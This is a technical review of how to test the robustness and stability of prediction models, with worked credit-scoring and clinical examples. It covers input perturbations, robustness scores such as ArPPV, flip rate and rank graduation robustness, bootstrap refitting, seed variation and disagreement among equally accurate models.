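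Scher and Trügler consider sampling feasible only for models with few inputs. That seems too pessimistic, because the standard error of an estimated probability depends on the number of draws, not on the number of inputs. With many inputs, specifying a believable joint distribution of errors is the harder task. Estimating the probability of very rare decision changes also takes many more draws.

Some other robustness scores use the distance to the nearest counterfactual, the closest altered record that would get a different decision. This distance doesn't determine the probability that an error changes the decision. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose income is too low or whose debt is too high, and errors in the two are independent and normally distributed. Applicants A and B are both approved. A's income is 1.5 error standard deviations above the limit, and A's debt is nowhere near its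 limit. B is 1.5 error standard deviations from both limits. The nearest counterfactual is equally far away for both, but errors change the decision with probability 6.7% for A and 12.9% for B.

The likely size of the error in each direction also matters. An applicant who earns 1,000 euros above the limit has a 16% chance of a mistaken refusal if the standard deviation of errors in income is 1,000 euros, and practically none if it is 100 euros. On two standard datasets, Scher and Trügler found that the two measures ranked the test records in partly different orders.

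Error models can also be based on knowledge of the equipment. *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings* (Benedick, Robert and Le Traon, 2021) imitated two faults of sensor networks. In one, readings arrive out of order. In the other, readings are lost and the receiving software fills them in with the average of their neighbors. Both can occur because a common network protocol does not reorder or resend data. The study altered between 1% and 20% of the readings in each series. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) extends the idea to a set of named faults, each with a severity from 0 to 1 and a rule for which sensors and which stretch of time it affects.

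### How large a budget

Published budgets are conventions, and they vary widely. Prakash and colleagues use 2% and 5% of a standard deviation for numeric inputs, PiML's examples use steps of 10%, and Sokolov and colleagues use 50% in one simulation. The R function *robustness_score* defaults to a noise level of 0.05.

Measured error is a better basis for the budget. If a check against tax records shows that stated incomes are off by about 1,000 euros, and incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, the budget for income is 5% of the standard deviation. Years in the job might need 1%, and a score the lender receives electronically from a credit bureau might need none. A single budget for all inputs is convenient, but it assumes that every input is equally error-prone relative to its spread.

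Testers who can't settle on one perturbation budget can test several and plot the results as a curve. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) compares models by fitting an S-shaped Gompertz curve to each one's results. The method first removes the curve's height, so it compares the noise levels at which models deteriorate, not how badly they do. A model whose error barely rises could therefore look no better than one whose error triples.

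The number of copies matters less. With *K* copies, the estimate of an applicant's root-mean-square movement has a relative error of roughly 1/√(2*K*), which is 22% for ten copies and 7% for the hundred that Prakash and colleagues use. Averaging over thousands of applicants removes most of this error, even with ten copies.

### Swapping the tails

Some SAFE papers use a tail swap instead of noise. For each input, *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* swaps the highest 5% of values with the lowest 5%, so the best-paid applicants exchange incomes with the worst-paid. Sokolov and colleagues repeat the swap with larger and larger tails, until each tail contains half the records and every value has moved to the opposite half of its distribution.

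For a normally distributed input, a 5% swap moves the affected values by about four standard deviations, roughly 80 times the typical noise under a 5% budget. With 20 independent inputs, 88% of applicants have at least one swapped value.

*Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* presents such perturbations as stand-ins for extreme events or cyber attacks, but it is hard to think of an economic event that would have this effect. A tail swap leaves each variable's distribution unchanged because it only moves values between applicants. The closure of a large employer lowers many incomes without raising others to match, and inflation raises nearly all of them. The closest real counterparts are incidents such as a faulty merge that attaches data to the wrong applicants, or deliberate tampering. A lender may well want to know how its model would perform in these cases, but they could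 happen however old the model is.

A good model's predictions should change a lot under a tail swap. *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* applied one to a linear model of bank employees' salary growth. The model scored 0.04, where the score is 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' mean squared change to (roughly) their variance. The paper interprets this as low robustness, consistent with a small sample. But under the same swap, a perfectly correct linear model with independent, normally distributed inputs would score about −0.75, however much data it was trained on.

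Replacing the tail swap with Gaussian noise can change both the level of the robustness score and how it correlates with other scores. Sokolov and colleagues measured the correlation across bootstrap samples between the robustness score and an explainability score, which measures how much the predictions change when the tester removes inputs. For a logistic regression on German credit records, the correlation was −0.14 under the tail swap and +0.54 under Gaussian noise. *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers* (2026) accordingly treats each perturbation mechanism as defining its own variant of RGR. RGR values are comparable only if they come from the same perturbation.

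### Images and text

For images, testers usually apply a recognizable corruption at several strengths. An example in the documentation of NRTK, a toolkit for testing image models, blurs the same image set at five strengths, so the five test runs differ only in blur. Testers can find out whether such results predict performance on naturally different images only by measuring it.

For text, common perturbations include typing errors, extra commas and synonyms. *Perturbations*, a documentation page for the testing product H2O Eval Studio, lists these and antonyms, and counts a model as not robust if its output changes significantly. That rule is wrong for antonyms, because a good model should answer differently if "approved" becomes "refused" in a customer's message.

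The perturbation should therefore preserve whatever determines the right answer, which can be hard to ensure. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) measures how much automatic scores for how well a caption fits a picture shift under changes such as flipping the picture vertically while keeping the caption. But a caption like "a lamp above a table" may be wrong after the flip, and a lower score would then be justified.

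Generative systems pose a different difficulty because the wording of their output often changes even when its meaning doesn't. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) alters programs in COBOL, an old business programming language, and records how often the result of each automatic check on the output changes. If a check's result nearly always changes, the system may be fragile, or the check may measure something superficial, such as output length.

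### Common faults

Many perturbed datasets contain impossible records, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job, even when every value lies within its observed range. Correlated noise makes these records rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The tester can discard records that break known rules and report how many they discarded.

The noise option in safeai, a Python library for the SAFE metrics, adds independent, unclipped noise of the same size to every column, so its effect depends on each column's units. If income is in euros and debt is a fraction of income, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes income by about ten cents but can turn a lightly indebted applicant into a heavily indebted one. Users therefore need to standardize the inputs first.

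A robustness test has to perturb the model's inputs to separate stable models from unstable ones. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) instead adds noise to the predictions, with a standard deviation half that of the predictions. The correlation between the original and noisy predictions is then about 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89 for any model whose predictions vary at all, regardless of how the model would respond to changed inputs.

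A budget can also be so large that a good model should change its predictions. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000 euros, a 50% budget moves an income of 30,000 below 20,000 or above 40,000 in about a third of the copies. Those copies represent different kinds of borrower. The tester can check past default rates at these incomes, and if they differ clearly, some change in the predictions is correct.

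When testing whether predictions will last, the most serious fault is to use noise unrelated to any expected drift. Suppose a lender expects wages and prices to rise by 3% a year. To test its model for two years ahead, the lender should raise every income by about 6% instead of adding random noise. An applicant's income of 30,000 euros would become about 31,800. If prices have risen equally, the applicant is no safer as a borrower, so any resulting fall in the predicted probability of default is an error that the lender can measure today.

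## Scoring how much the predictions change

After running a model on altered copies of its test records, a tester has two sets of predictions and needs to summarize the difference between them. The usual scores measure how far the predictions move, how many decisions change, how well the applicants keep their order, or how much performance against true outcomes falls. The same perturbation can look mild on one score and severe on another. Five invented loan applicants, with one altered copy each, are enough to show this:

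| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted default probability before | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Predicted default probability after | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Rank before | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank after | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

### How far the predictions move

ArPPV, the average root perturbed prediction volatility of Prakash and colleagues, starts with a single applicant. Let *ŷᵢ* be applicant *i*'s original prediction and *ŷᵢₖ* the prediction for the *k*-th of *K* copies. The applicant's own volatility is the root-mean-square movement, and ArPPV is its average over all *n* applicants:

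$$\text{rPPV}_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat y_{ik}-\hat y_i)^2}\qquad\quad \text{ArPPV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{rPPV}_i$$

With one copy each, rPPV is the size of the change in the prediction. ArPPV is therefore (0.02 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points.

ArPPV takes the root for each applicant before averaging, so a few large changes have little effect on it. If the predictions for 1% of applicants change by 0.50 and the rest stay the same, ArPPV is only 0.005. Taking the root after averaging the squared changes would give 0.05. A lender who sees only the smaller number could overlook a group of applicants whose predictions are nearly worthless, so it makes sense to report the highest individual values too.

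ArPPV is measured in the same units as the prediction and generally has no upper limit, so Prakash and colleagues recommend it for comparing models, not for judging a single model. Even comparisons can mislead, because ArPPV favors models whose predictions stay close to the average. If all ten predictions in the table moved halfway toward 0.46, the original average, ArPPV would halve to 0.037, although the predictions would still change in the same directions and by the same relative amounts.

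The R function *robustness_score* avoids this by dividing the mean squared movement by the variance of the original predictions. It then subtracts the result from 1 and replaces negative scores with 0. The predictions for the five applicants score 1 − 0.0076 / 0.113 = 0.93, and shrinking them all toward their average doesn't change the score. A model that always predicts the same value still scores 1, and the manual page, TrustworthyMLR's *Robustness Score Under Input Perturbation* (2026), uses such a model as its example of perfect robustness.

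### How many decisions flip

An applicant usually cares less about the probability than about the decision. If *d* turns a prediction into approval or refusal, the flip rate is the share of copies that get a different decision from the original:

$$\text{flip rate}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[d(\hat y_{ik})\neq d(\hat y_i)\big]$$

If the lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability exceeds 0.33, the perturbation turns B's approval into a refusal and C's refusal into an approval, so two of the five decisions flip. The lender still approves two applicants, so it would miss these changes if it monitored only its approval rate.

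With a cutoff of 0.50, no decision flips. An applicant's decision changes only if the cutoff lies between the old and new predictions, so averaging the flip rate over all cutoffs from 0 to 1 gives the mean absolute change in prediction, again 0.074. With one copy per applicant, ArPPV is the expected flip rate if the lender's cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For any particular cutoff, the flip rate depends heavily on how many applicants have predictions close to it.

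### Whether the applicants keep their order

A lender that funds the safest thousand applicants each month needs only the applicants' ranking. Rank graduation robustness (RGR) measures how well a perturbation preserves that ranking. To compute RGR, the tester sorts the applicants by their perturbed predictions, lowest first, and keeps a running total of their original predictions. The order is now A, C, B, D, E, and the totals are 0.10, 0.50, 0.70, 1.40 and 2.30. Plotting these totals gives the concordance curve.

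If the order had stayed the same, the totals would have been 0.10, 0.30, 0.70, 1.40 and 2.30. This is the Lorenz curve, the lowest curve any ordering can produce. A complete reversal gives the highest one, the dual Lorenz curve, with totals of 0.90, 1.60, 2.00, 2.20 and 2.30. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* compares the areas between these curves:

$$\text{RGR}=1-\frac{\text{area between concordance and Lorenz curves}}{\text{area between dual Lorenz and Lorenz curves}}$$

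All three curves start and end at the same points, so the tester can add up the differences between the totals instead of calculating the areas between the curves. The differences sum to 0.20 in the numerator and 4.20 in the denominator, so the RGR is 1 − 0.20/4.20 = 0.952.

The formula has a simpler equivalent. Let *rᵢ* and *sᵢ* be applicant *i*'s ranks before and after the perturbation. An applicant with rank *s* enters the running total at step *s* and stays in it for *n* + 1 − *s* steps. The concordance totals therefore add up to Σ(*n* + 1 − *sᵢ*)*ŷᵢ*, the Lorenz totals to Σ(*n* + 1 − *rᵢ*)*ŷᵢ* and the dual Lorenz totals to Σ*rᵢŷᵢ*. The average rank is the same in any order, so the differences are covariances:

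$$\sum_i (r_i-s_i)\,\hat y_i = n\,[\operatorname{cov}(\hat y,r)-\operatorname{cov}(\hat y,s)]$$

$$\sum_i (2r_i-n-1)\,\hat y_i = 2n\operatorname{cov}(\hat y,r)$$

Dividing the upper line by the lower one and subtracting the result from 1 gives

$$\text{RGR}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\operatorname{cov}(\hat y,s)}{\operatorname{cov}(\hat y,r)}\right)$$

In the example, the covariances are 0.38 and 0.42, and RGR is again 0.952. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) defines a coefficient of the same form with ranks in place of the original predictions, which gives 0.95 here. The covariance formula for RGR works equally well for quantities that can be negative, such as investment returns, because adding a constant to every prediction changes neither covariance. It therefore avoids a drawback that *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* lists for RGR, which is that Lorenz curves need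 non-negative values.

RGR is easiest to interpret as the share of applicant pairs that keep their order, with each pair weighted by the gap between its original predictions. Only B and C change places. They are one of ten pairs, but their gap of 0.20 is less than 5% of the 4.20 total across all pairs.

RGR grew out of an accuracy measure, rank graduation accuracy (RGA), which Raffinetti introduced in 2023 and the paper *RGA* developed further. RGA uses true outcomes where RGR uses original predictions, and the model's predictions where RGR uses perturbed ones. When outcomes are 0 or 1, RGA equals the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. For loans, AUC is the share of pairs of one defaulter and one repayer in which the defaulter has the higher predicted probability of default. RGA matches it because the gap in outcomes is 1 for those pairs and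 0 for all others.

RGR therefore has the scale of an AUC. Perturbed predictions that have nothing to do with the original ones score about 0.5, not 0, and only a complete reversal scores 0. This makes published values look better than they are. For its model of salary growth under a 5% tail swap, *Correlation Metrics for Safe Artificial Intelligence* gives an RGR of 0.76 next to the score of 0.04 from squared movements. The paper puts the difference down to ranks being more robust than values. But if the predictions are normally distributed and the perturbation doesn't change their mean or spread, the value-based score is 4 × RGR − 3, which converts 0.762 into 0.05. Most of the difference is thus a matter of scale. (The conversion is rougher for the paper's logistic regression, where it gives 0.16 and the paper reports 0.06.)

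### Versions of RGR that disagree

The SAFE sources do not all use the same formula. *SAFE Quantum Machine Learning with Variational Quantum Classifiers* defines the score as 1 minus a distance between two distributions, divided by the Gini index, a measure of inequality. Taken literally, the formula compares only how often each predicted value occurs, so B and C could swap predictions without changing the score. It measures order only if the two "distributions" are the Lorenz and concordance curves.

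The Python library safeai uses these curves, but it weights the gap between them at each step by the original prediction at that rank and leaves the denominator unweighted. For the five applicants this gives 0.979 instead of 0.952, and a complete reversal would score 0.265 instead of 0. The link to AUC also no longer holds. With two repayers and two defaulters, and one of the four defaulter-repayer pairs in the wrong order, the AUC is 0.75 but the library's formula gives 1. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* also proposes a weighted version, with matching weights in the numerator and denominator, which gives 0.968 for the five applicants. An RGR is hard to interpret unless the report gives its formula.

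There is also an area version, AURGR, which averages RGR over increasing strengths of perturbation:

$$\text{AURGR}=\int_0^1 \text{RGR}(p)\,dp$$

Here *p* runs from no perturbation to the strongest one in the test, so AURGR depends on how strong that perturbation is. If RGR falls steadily by 0.1 for every 10% of noise, AURGR is 0.95 for a test that ends at 10% noise and 0.90 for one that ends at 20%. In Sokolov and colleagues' full tail swap, half of the area on an evenly spaced grid comes from swaps that displace more than half the values in each column.

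safeai can also multiply the whole curve by the model's accuracy score, RGA. A model with an RGR of 0.95 at every strength and an RGA of 0.70 then gets 0.665, less than the 0.68 of a model with an RGR of 0.85 and an RGA of 0.80. The second model looks more robust only because it is more accurate.

### When the order hides the change

RGR uses only the order of the perturbed predictions, so any change that preserves the order leaves the score at 1. Suppose a model predicts default probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45 for five applicants, and a perturbation doubles all five. RGR stays at 1, even though the average prediction is now 46% and, if the original predictions were calibrated, only about 23% of such applicants default.

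The opposite happens when the predictions are nearly equal. Suppose they are 0.030, 0.031, 0.032, 0.033 and 0.034, and the perturbation reverses their order. No prediction moves by more than 0.4 percentage points, but RGR is 0.

| Perturbation | ArPPV | Flips at a cutoff of 0.33 | RGR | *robustness_score* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.074 | 2 of 5 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Every prediction doubles | 0.230 | 1 of 5 | 1 | 0 |
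| Nearly equal predictions reverse | 0.002 | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 |

The right score therefore depends on how the lender uses the predictions. ArPPV suits a lender that bases prices on predicted risk, the flip rate suits one that applies a fixed cutoff, and RGR suits one that funds a fixed number of applicants. However, RGR gives no special weight to swaps near the funding limit, which matter most to that lender.

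### Performance against true outcomes

None of the scores so far uses true outcomes. If the tester has them, it can also measure the rise in average loss:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i,k}L(y_i,\hat y_{ik})-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(y_i,\hat y_i)$$

This assumes that the altered applicant would have had the same outcome as the real one. For measures where higher is better, such as AUC, the tester reports the fall instead.

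Suppose C, D and E later default while A and B repay. The perturbation raises the average squared error from 0.102 to 0.142 and lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.83. If B, D and E default instead, the same perturbation lowers the error from 0.182 to 0.122 and raises the AUC from 0.83 to 1. ArPPV, the flip rate and RGR are the same in both cases.

For squared error, the rise has two parts:

$$\Delta=\underbrace{\text{mean}\,(\hat y_{ik}-\hat y_i)^2}_{\text{squared movement}}+2\,\underbrace{\text{mean}\,(\hat y_{ik}-\hat y_i)(\hat y_i-y_i)}_{\text{movement}\,\times\,\text{existing error}}$$

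Random noise often moves predictions up and down with little relation to the model's existing errors, so the product term is close to zero. The squared error then rises only slightly, by about 0.0025 if every prediction moves by 0.05. But if C, D and E default, the product term contributes 0.033 of the 0.040 rise.

Fewer flips can accompany worse predictions. Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, tested a cascade of two image classifiers. A small model handles each image first and passes it to a larger, more accurate model if the small model's confidence is below 0.7. They used sequences of 30 progressively degraded frames and measured the flip rate, which is the share of pairs of consecutive frames where the predicted class changed.

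Weather effects such as snow and fog reduced the flip rate by 67% on a 10-class task and by 76% on a 100-class task. But across the types of perturbation, accuracy fell from 0.92 to between 0.80 and 0.85 on the 10-class task, and from 0.74 to between 0.51 and 0.59 on the 100-class task. The cascade also passed fewer images to the large model (34% to 39% on the 10-class task, instead of about 50%). Mitra and colleagues conclude that the predictions became more stable because the cascade relied more on its weaker model.

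The exact size of the drop in flips is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain its baseline. Thirty identical clean frames would produce no flips. Comparing consecutive frames can also understate how much the predictions change. A model that switches to a wrong class at the second frame and stays there flips once in 29 comparisons, despite being wrong in 29 of the 30 frames. Comparing each frame with the original clean image would count all 29 wrong frames.

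### Three models of credit card default

Prakash and colleagues used ArPPV to compare a logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a neural network on the Taiwanese credit card data. They made 100 altered copies of each test record. The table shows each model's AUC, and its ArPPV with only the numeric inputs perturbed and a 5% budget. Raw noise has the same scale for every cardholder, while adaptive noise is smaller where the data are dense.

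| | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, training data | 0.753 | 0.813 | 0.792 |
| AUC, test data | 0.745 | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| ArPPV, raw correlated noise | 0.422 | 0.521 | 0.499 |
| ArPPV, raw independent noise | 0.378 | 0.456 | 0.426 |
| ArPPV, adaptive correlated noise | 0.118 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| ArPPV, adaptive independent noise | 0.107 | 0.152 | 0.139 |

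The paper does not state the scale of these ArPPV values. It says that predictions for yes-or-no outcomes are probabilities, but 0.521 would then mean that predictions moved by an average of about 52 percentage points under 5% noise. That is hard to believe, especially because the boosted trees still had the best AUC on the perturbed data. The values may be in log odds or on some other scale, so they can only safely be compared with each other. For example, under raw correlated noise, the boosted trees' predictions move 23% more than the logistic regression's.

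Under the raw scheme, independent noise gives values 10% to 15% lower than correlated noise. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to groups of highly correlated inputs, such as the monthly bills. The three models rank in the same order in all four rows, and that order matches the ranking of their gaps between training and test AUC. This fits the idea that overfitted models are less stable, but three models on one dataset are very weak evidence.

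The order changes with the variables the tester perturbs:

| Inputs perturbed | Most stable | Middle | Least stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric only, 5% budget | Logistic regression | Neural network | Boosted trees |
| Categorical only | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| Both, raw noise, 5% and 20% budgets | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |

Prakash and colleagues attribute the network's poor result on categories to its heavier reliance on sex, education and marital status. The results also depend on the budget. As the numeric noise grows, the network's ArPPV rises faster than that of the other models. When all inputs change together, the boosted trees and the logistic regression are both fairly stable at small budgets, but the boosted trees are the more stable of the two at larger ones. Someone could therefore choose a setting that ranks the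 boosted trees first or last, depending on whether they wanted to recommend them, which is a good reason to fix the perturbation before seeing any scores.

Prakash and colleagues preferred the boosted trees. The trees' AUC fell more sharply under raw noise than the logistic regression's, but it remained the highest of the three and varied least across the 100 perturbed datasets. The logistic regression's better ArPPV did not outweigh its weaker test performance. The choice seems reasonable for predictions made now, but the study did not follow the models over later months, so it can't show which would have lasted longest.

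### Finding where a model is unstable

An average such as ArPPV gives no indication of which applicants have unstable predictions. To find them, Prakash and colleagues take the 5% or 10% of records with the highest rPPV and compare them with the rest, one variable at a time. The population stability index (PSI) measures the difference. If a share *p_b* of the other records and a share *q_b* of the unstable ones fall into bin *b*, then

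$$\text{PSI}=\sum_b (q_b-p_b)\ln\frac{q_b}{p_b}$$

A variable with a high PSI has a very different distribution among the unstable records than among the rest, so it may help explain the instability. For one month's payment status, the most common value covered 88% of the cardholders with the least stable boosted-tree predictions but 51% of the others. This bin alone adds (0.88 − 0.51) × ln(0.88 / 0.51) ≈ 0.20 to the PSI.

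But the total for that variable was infinite, because 0.02% of the other cardholders had one value that none of the unstable ones had. Without that bin, the PSI would have been about 0.85. Testers should merge such rare values before calculating the index. They should also expect false positives, since a variable can have a high PSI merely because it is correlated with the one causing the problem.

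An alternative is to fit a small decision tree that predicts each record's rPPV from its inputs. The tree's splits describe the unstable regions directly, for example as cardholders with a bill below some amount. With either method, the next step is to perturb one suspect variable at a time and plot rPPV against that variable's value. For the boosted trees, this confirmed that a bill variable was a major source of volatility, more so than in the other two models.

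Prakash and colleagues compare the volatility plot with a partial dependence plot to tell proper sensitivity from instability. The partial dependence plot shows the model's average prediction as one variable changes and the other inputs keep their recorded values. High volatility where this curve is steep suggests that the model is responding to a transition it has learned. But that transition may be a chance pattern the model has fitted, which would also make the curve steep. Establishing whether it is real requires knowledge of lending or further data.

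The paper also checks whether the prediction moves in only one direction as the variable rises within a small neighborhood. A zigzag suggests instability, since a bill of 50,000 dollars is unlikely to be riskier than bills of both 49,000 and 51,000. The paper proposes counting changes in the second derivative, but this doesn't reliably show whether the prediction changes direction. An S-shaped curve can rise throughout while its second derivative changes sign, and a U-shaped curve can reverse direction without any such change. It is better to sort the altered copies by the perturbed variable and count how often the prediction switches between rising and falling.

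For the bill variable, the boosted trees' partial dependence curve was jagged and reversed direction many times, while the neural network learned a similar overall pattern with few or no reversals. This points to instability in the trees. For a past payment amount, the trees' curve had both a sharp transition and many reversals, so Prakash and colleagues attribute the volatility to a mix of proper sensitivity and instability. They suggest constraining the trees' predictions to move in only one direction as a variable increases, where that makes sense.

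Such a constraint would still allow a single jump in the wrong place. Suppose the predicted default probability jumps from 12% to 20% when debt passes 50,000 euros. The lender can compare actual default rates among held-out borrowers just below and just above that amount. With 1,000 borrowers on each side, a real difference of 8 percentage points is almost five standard errors, so the lender can easily confirm it. With 100 on each side, the same difference is only about one and a half standard errors, too little to tell a real threshold from an accident of the training sample.

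## Retraining on resampled data

A tester can check how much a model depends on its particular training sample by drawing another sample, retraining the model, and comparing the predictions on the same inputs. Much of the work on this test comes from medicine, where researchers ask whether a patient's predicted risk would have been different if the study had recruited other patients.

### The procedure

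Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, recommend a procedure that amounts to this:

1. Use the original model to predict the risk of every person in the training data.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size from those data.
3. Repeat the entire model-building procedure on the bootstrap sample.
4. Use the refitted model to predict the risk of every person in the original data.
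5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are at least 200 refitted models, then compare each person's predictions.

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. If a lender originally picked 12 of 40 inputs because they fitted well, it has to pick again from all 40 each time it refits the model. Keeping the same 12 would hide how much the choice of inputs changes from one resample to the next.

Riley and Collins set the minimum at 200 refits and give 1,000 as an example. With 200, the lowest 2.5% of the predictions for a person consists of only five values, so the ends of the range are only rough estimates. If one refit takes ten minutes, 200 take about 33 hours, so testers seldom do this for very large models.

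The usual picture is a prediction instability plot. Each person's original prediction is on the horizontal axis, and all the refitted predictions for that person are on the vertical axis, so a tall column of points means an unstable prediction. The usual number is the mean absolute prediction error (MAPE). For person *i*, with original prediction *p̂ᵢ* and prediction *p̂_bi* from refit *b*,

$$\text{MAPE}_i=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}|\hat p_{bi}-\hat p_i|$$

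This measure compares predictions only with other predictions, even though its name includes the word "error". For decisions, the classification instability index is the share of refitted models that classify a person differently from the original model at a given threshold.

### A patient with a stated risk of 0.20

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, used data from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1993. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 died within 30 days. They trained a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, which shrinks weak effects and can remove them, on a random 500 patients, 35 of whom died. Its AUC was 0.82, slightly higher than the 0.80 for the same kind of model trained on all the patients, so a researcher with only those 500 patients might have been pleased with it.

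When the model was refitted on 500 bootstrap samples, the predicted risk for a patient whose stated risk was 0.20 ranged from about 0 to 0.8. Repeating the procedure with all 40,830 patients narrowed the range to 0.15 to 0.25.

Suppose a patient has a stated risk of 0.20, and ten refitted models give risks of 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26, 0.33, 0.45 and 0.62. The average distance from 0.20 is 0.13, which is the patient's MAPE. If doctors treat anyone with a risk of at least 0.10, two of the ten refits would change the decision from treatment to no treatment, so the classification instability index is 20%. At the same threshold, Riley and colleagues found an index of about 15% to 20% for some patients with a stated risk of 0.20. The AUC did little to reveal this instability, since 95% of the refitted models had an AUC between 0.77 and 0.82.

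A wide bootstrap range doesn't always affect the decision. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, a child with a stated risk of 0.20 had a bootstrap range of 0.10 to 0.30, but the threshold for high risk was 0.08, so the whole range counted as high risk. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* applies the same reasoning before training, to work out how narrow the ranges must be for the decisions at hand and how many people that requires.

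Refitting can even change the best single estimate, which matters near a decision threshold. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The fitted equation gives 0.051, just above his threshold, but the average over the bootstrap models is 0.047, just below it. They argue that models should come with information about this uncertainty, though doctors need not pass it on to every patient.

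### Sample size and type of model

Riley and Collins also used the GUSTO-I data to compare several ways of building a model. All the models in this table used the same seven candidate predictors:

| Training data | Model | Average MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| 40,830 patients | Logistic regression | 0.0027 |
| 300 patients | Logistic regression | 0.030 |
| 752 patients | Logistic regression with lasso | 0.019 |
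| 752 patients | Random forest, default settings | 0.047 |
| 752 patients | Random forest, trees limited to depth 3 | 0.019 |
| 752 patients | Same, with 300 patients set aside for recalibration | 0.045 |

The first two rows fit the rule that sampling variation usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The large sample is 136 times the size of the small one, so the average MAPE should be about 11.7 times lower, and it is 11 times lower. A lender that wants to halve the instability therefore needs about four times as many loans.

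The forest's settings mattered as much as the choice between a forest and a regression. With default settings, the refitted forests gave risks from about 0 to 1 to patients whose original risk was 0.6 or more. Part of this spread probably comes from scoring the same patients used for training. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of them, and a deep tree can nearly memorize the outcomes of the rest, so a patient who died may get a high risk from forests trained on that patient and a low risk from the others. A lender interested in next month's applicants should compare the refits on people who were in none of the training samples.

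Like other scores that ignore outcomes, MAPE favors a constant model. With 500 patients, predicting the training sample's overall death rate for every patient would give an average MAPE of about 0.009, compared with 0.023 for the lasso model of Riley and colleagues.

### Random seeds

Some models change even when the data don't. A neural network starts from random weights and processes the records in random order, and the seed, a number that the programmer sets, determines both. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the two sources of variation. They simulated patients with known risks and refitted each model 100 times, either on new samples or on one fixed sample with new seeds. The table shows the width of the middle 95% of predictions for people whose true risk was between 0.4 and 0.5:

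| | New samples of 500 | New seeds, 500 | New samples of 5,000 | New seeds, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.260 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.491 | 0.137 | 0.154 | 0.093 |

With 5,000 training records, both models were 74.1% accurate and had almost the same log loss, but the network's range under resampling was nearly twice as wide as the logistic regression's. The random seed doesn't affect the logistic regression because its optimizer is deterministic.

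The network's seed range is 28% as wide as its resampling range in the small sample and 60% as wide with 5,000 records. Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable, which is too strong for the small sample. Ten times as much data narrowed the resampling range by a factor of 3.2, almost √10, but the seed range by a factor of only 1.5. For a lender with a lot of data and a neural network, the seed could therefore cause much of the variation between retrained models.

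Published flip rates also differ in what they compare. Miller and Blume compare refits with one another, while the classification instability index compares each refit with the original model. If 20% of refits disagree with the original about a patient, the index is 20%, but two randomly chosen refits disagree with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Refitting usually produces many models with nearly the same accuracy. The set of all models within a small margin of the best one is called the Rashomon set. Its members can disagree because they can make their mistakes on different people. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of one model with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. The two might disagree on only 1% of cases, if the second corrects some of the first one's errors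 and makes no new ones, or on as many as 19%, if they have no errors in common.

Estimates of the actual disagreement appear to differ widely. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found that 44% of people in data on arrests of criminal defendants got conflicting predictions from models in the set, a share called ambiguity. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied sources of randomness in training, such as the order of the records, and found ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy.

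In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models to predict whether people released from Catalan prisons would return. On average, two of these models agreed about 91% of people.

Much of the gap comes from how disagreement is measured. A case counts as ambiguous if even one of the 78 models differs from the rest, so ambiguity cannot fall as the set grows. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of people, so ambiguity was about 30%, while pairwise disagreement in the same set was 9%. The models may also have agreed more than usual because Singh and Castillo did not allow any risk factor to lower a score. Most of the disagreement was about people close to the decision boundary.

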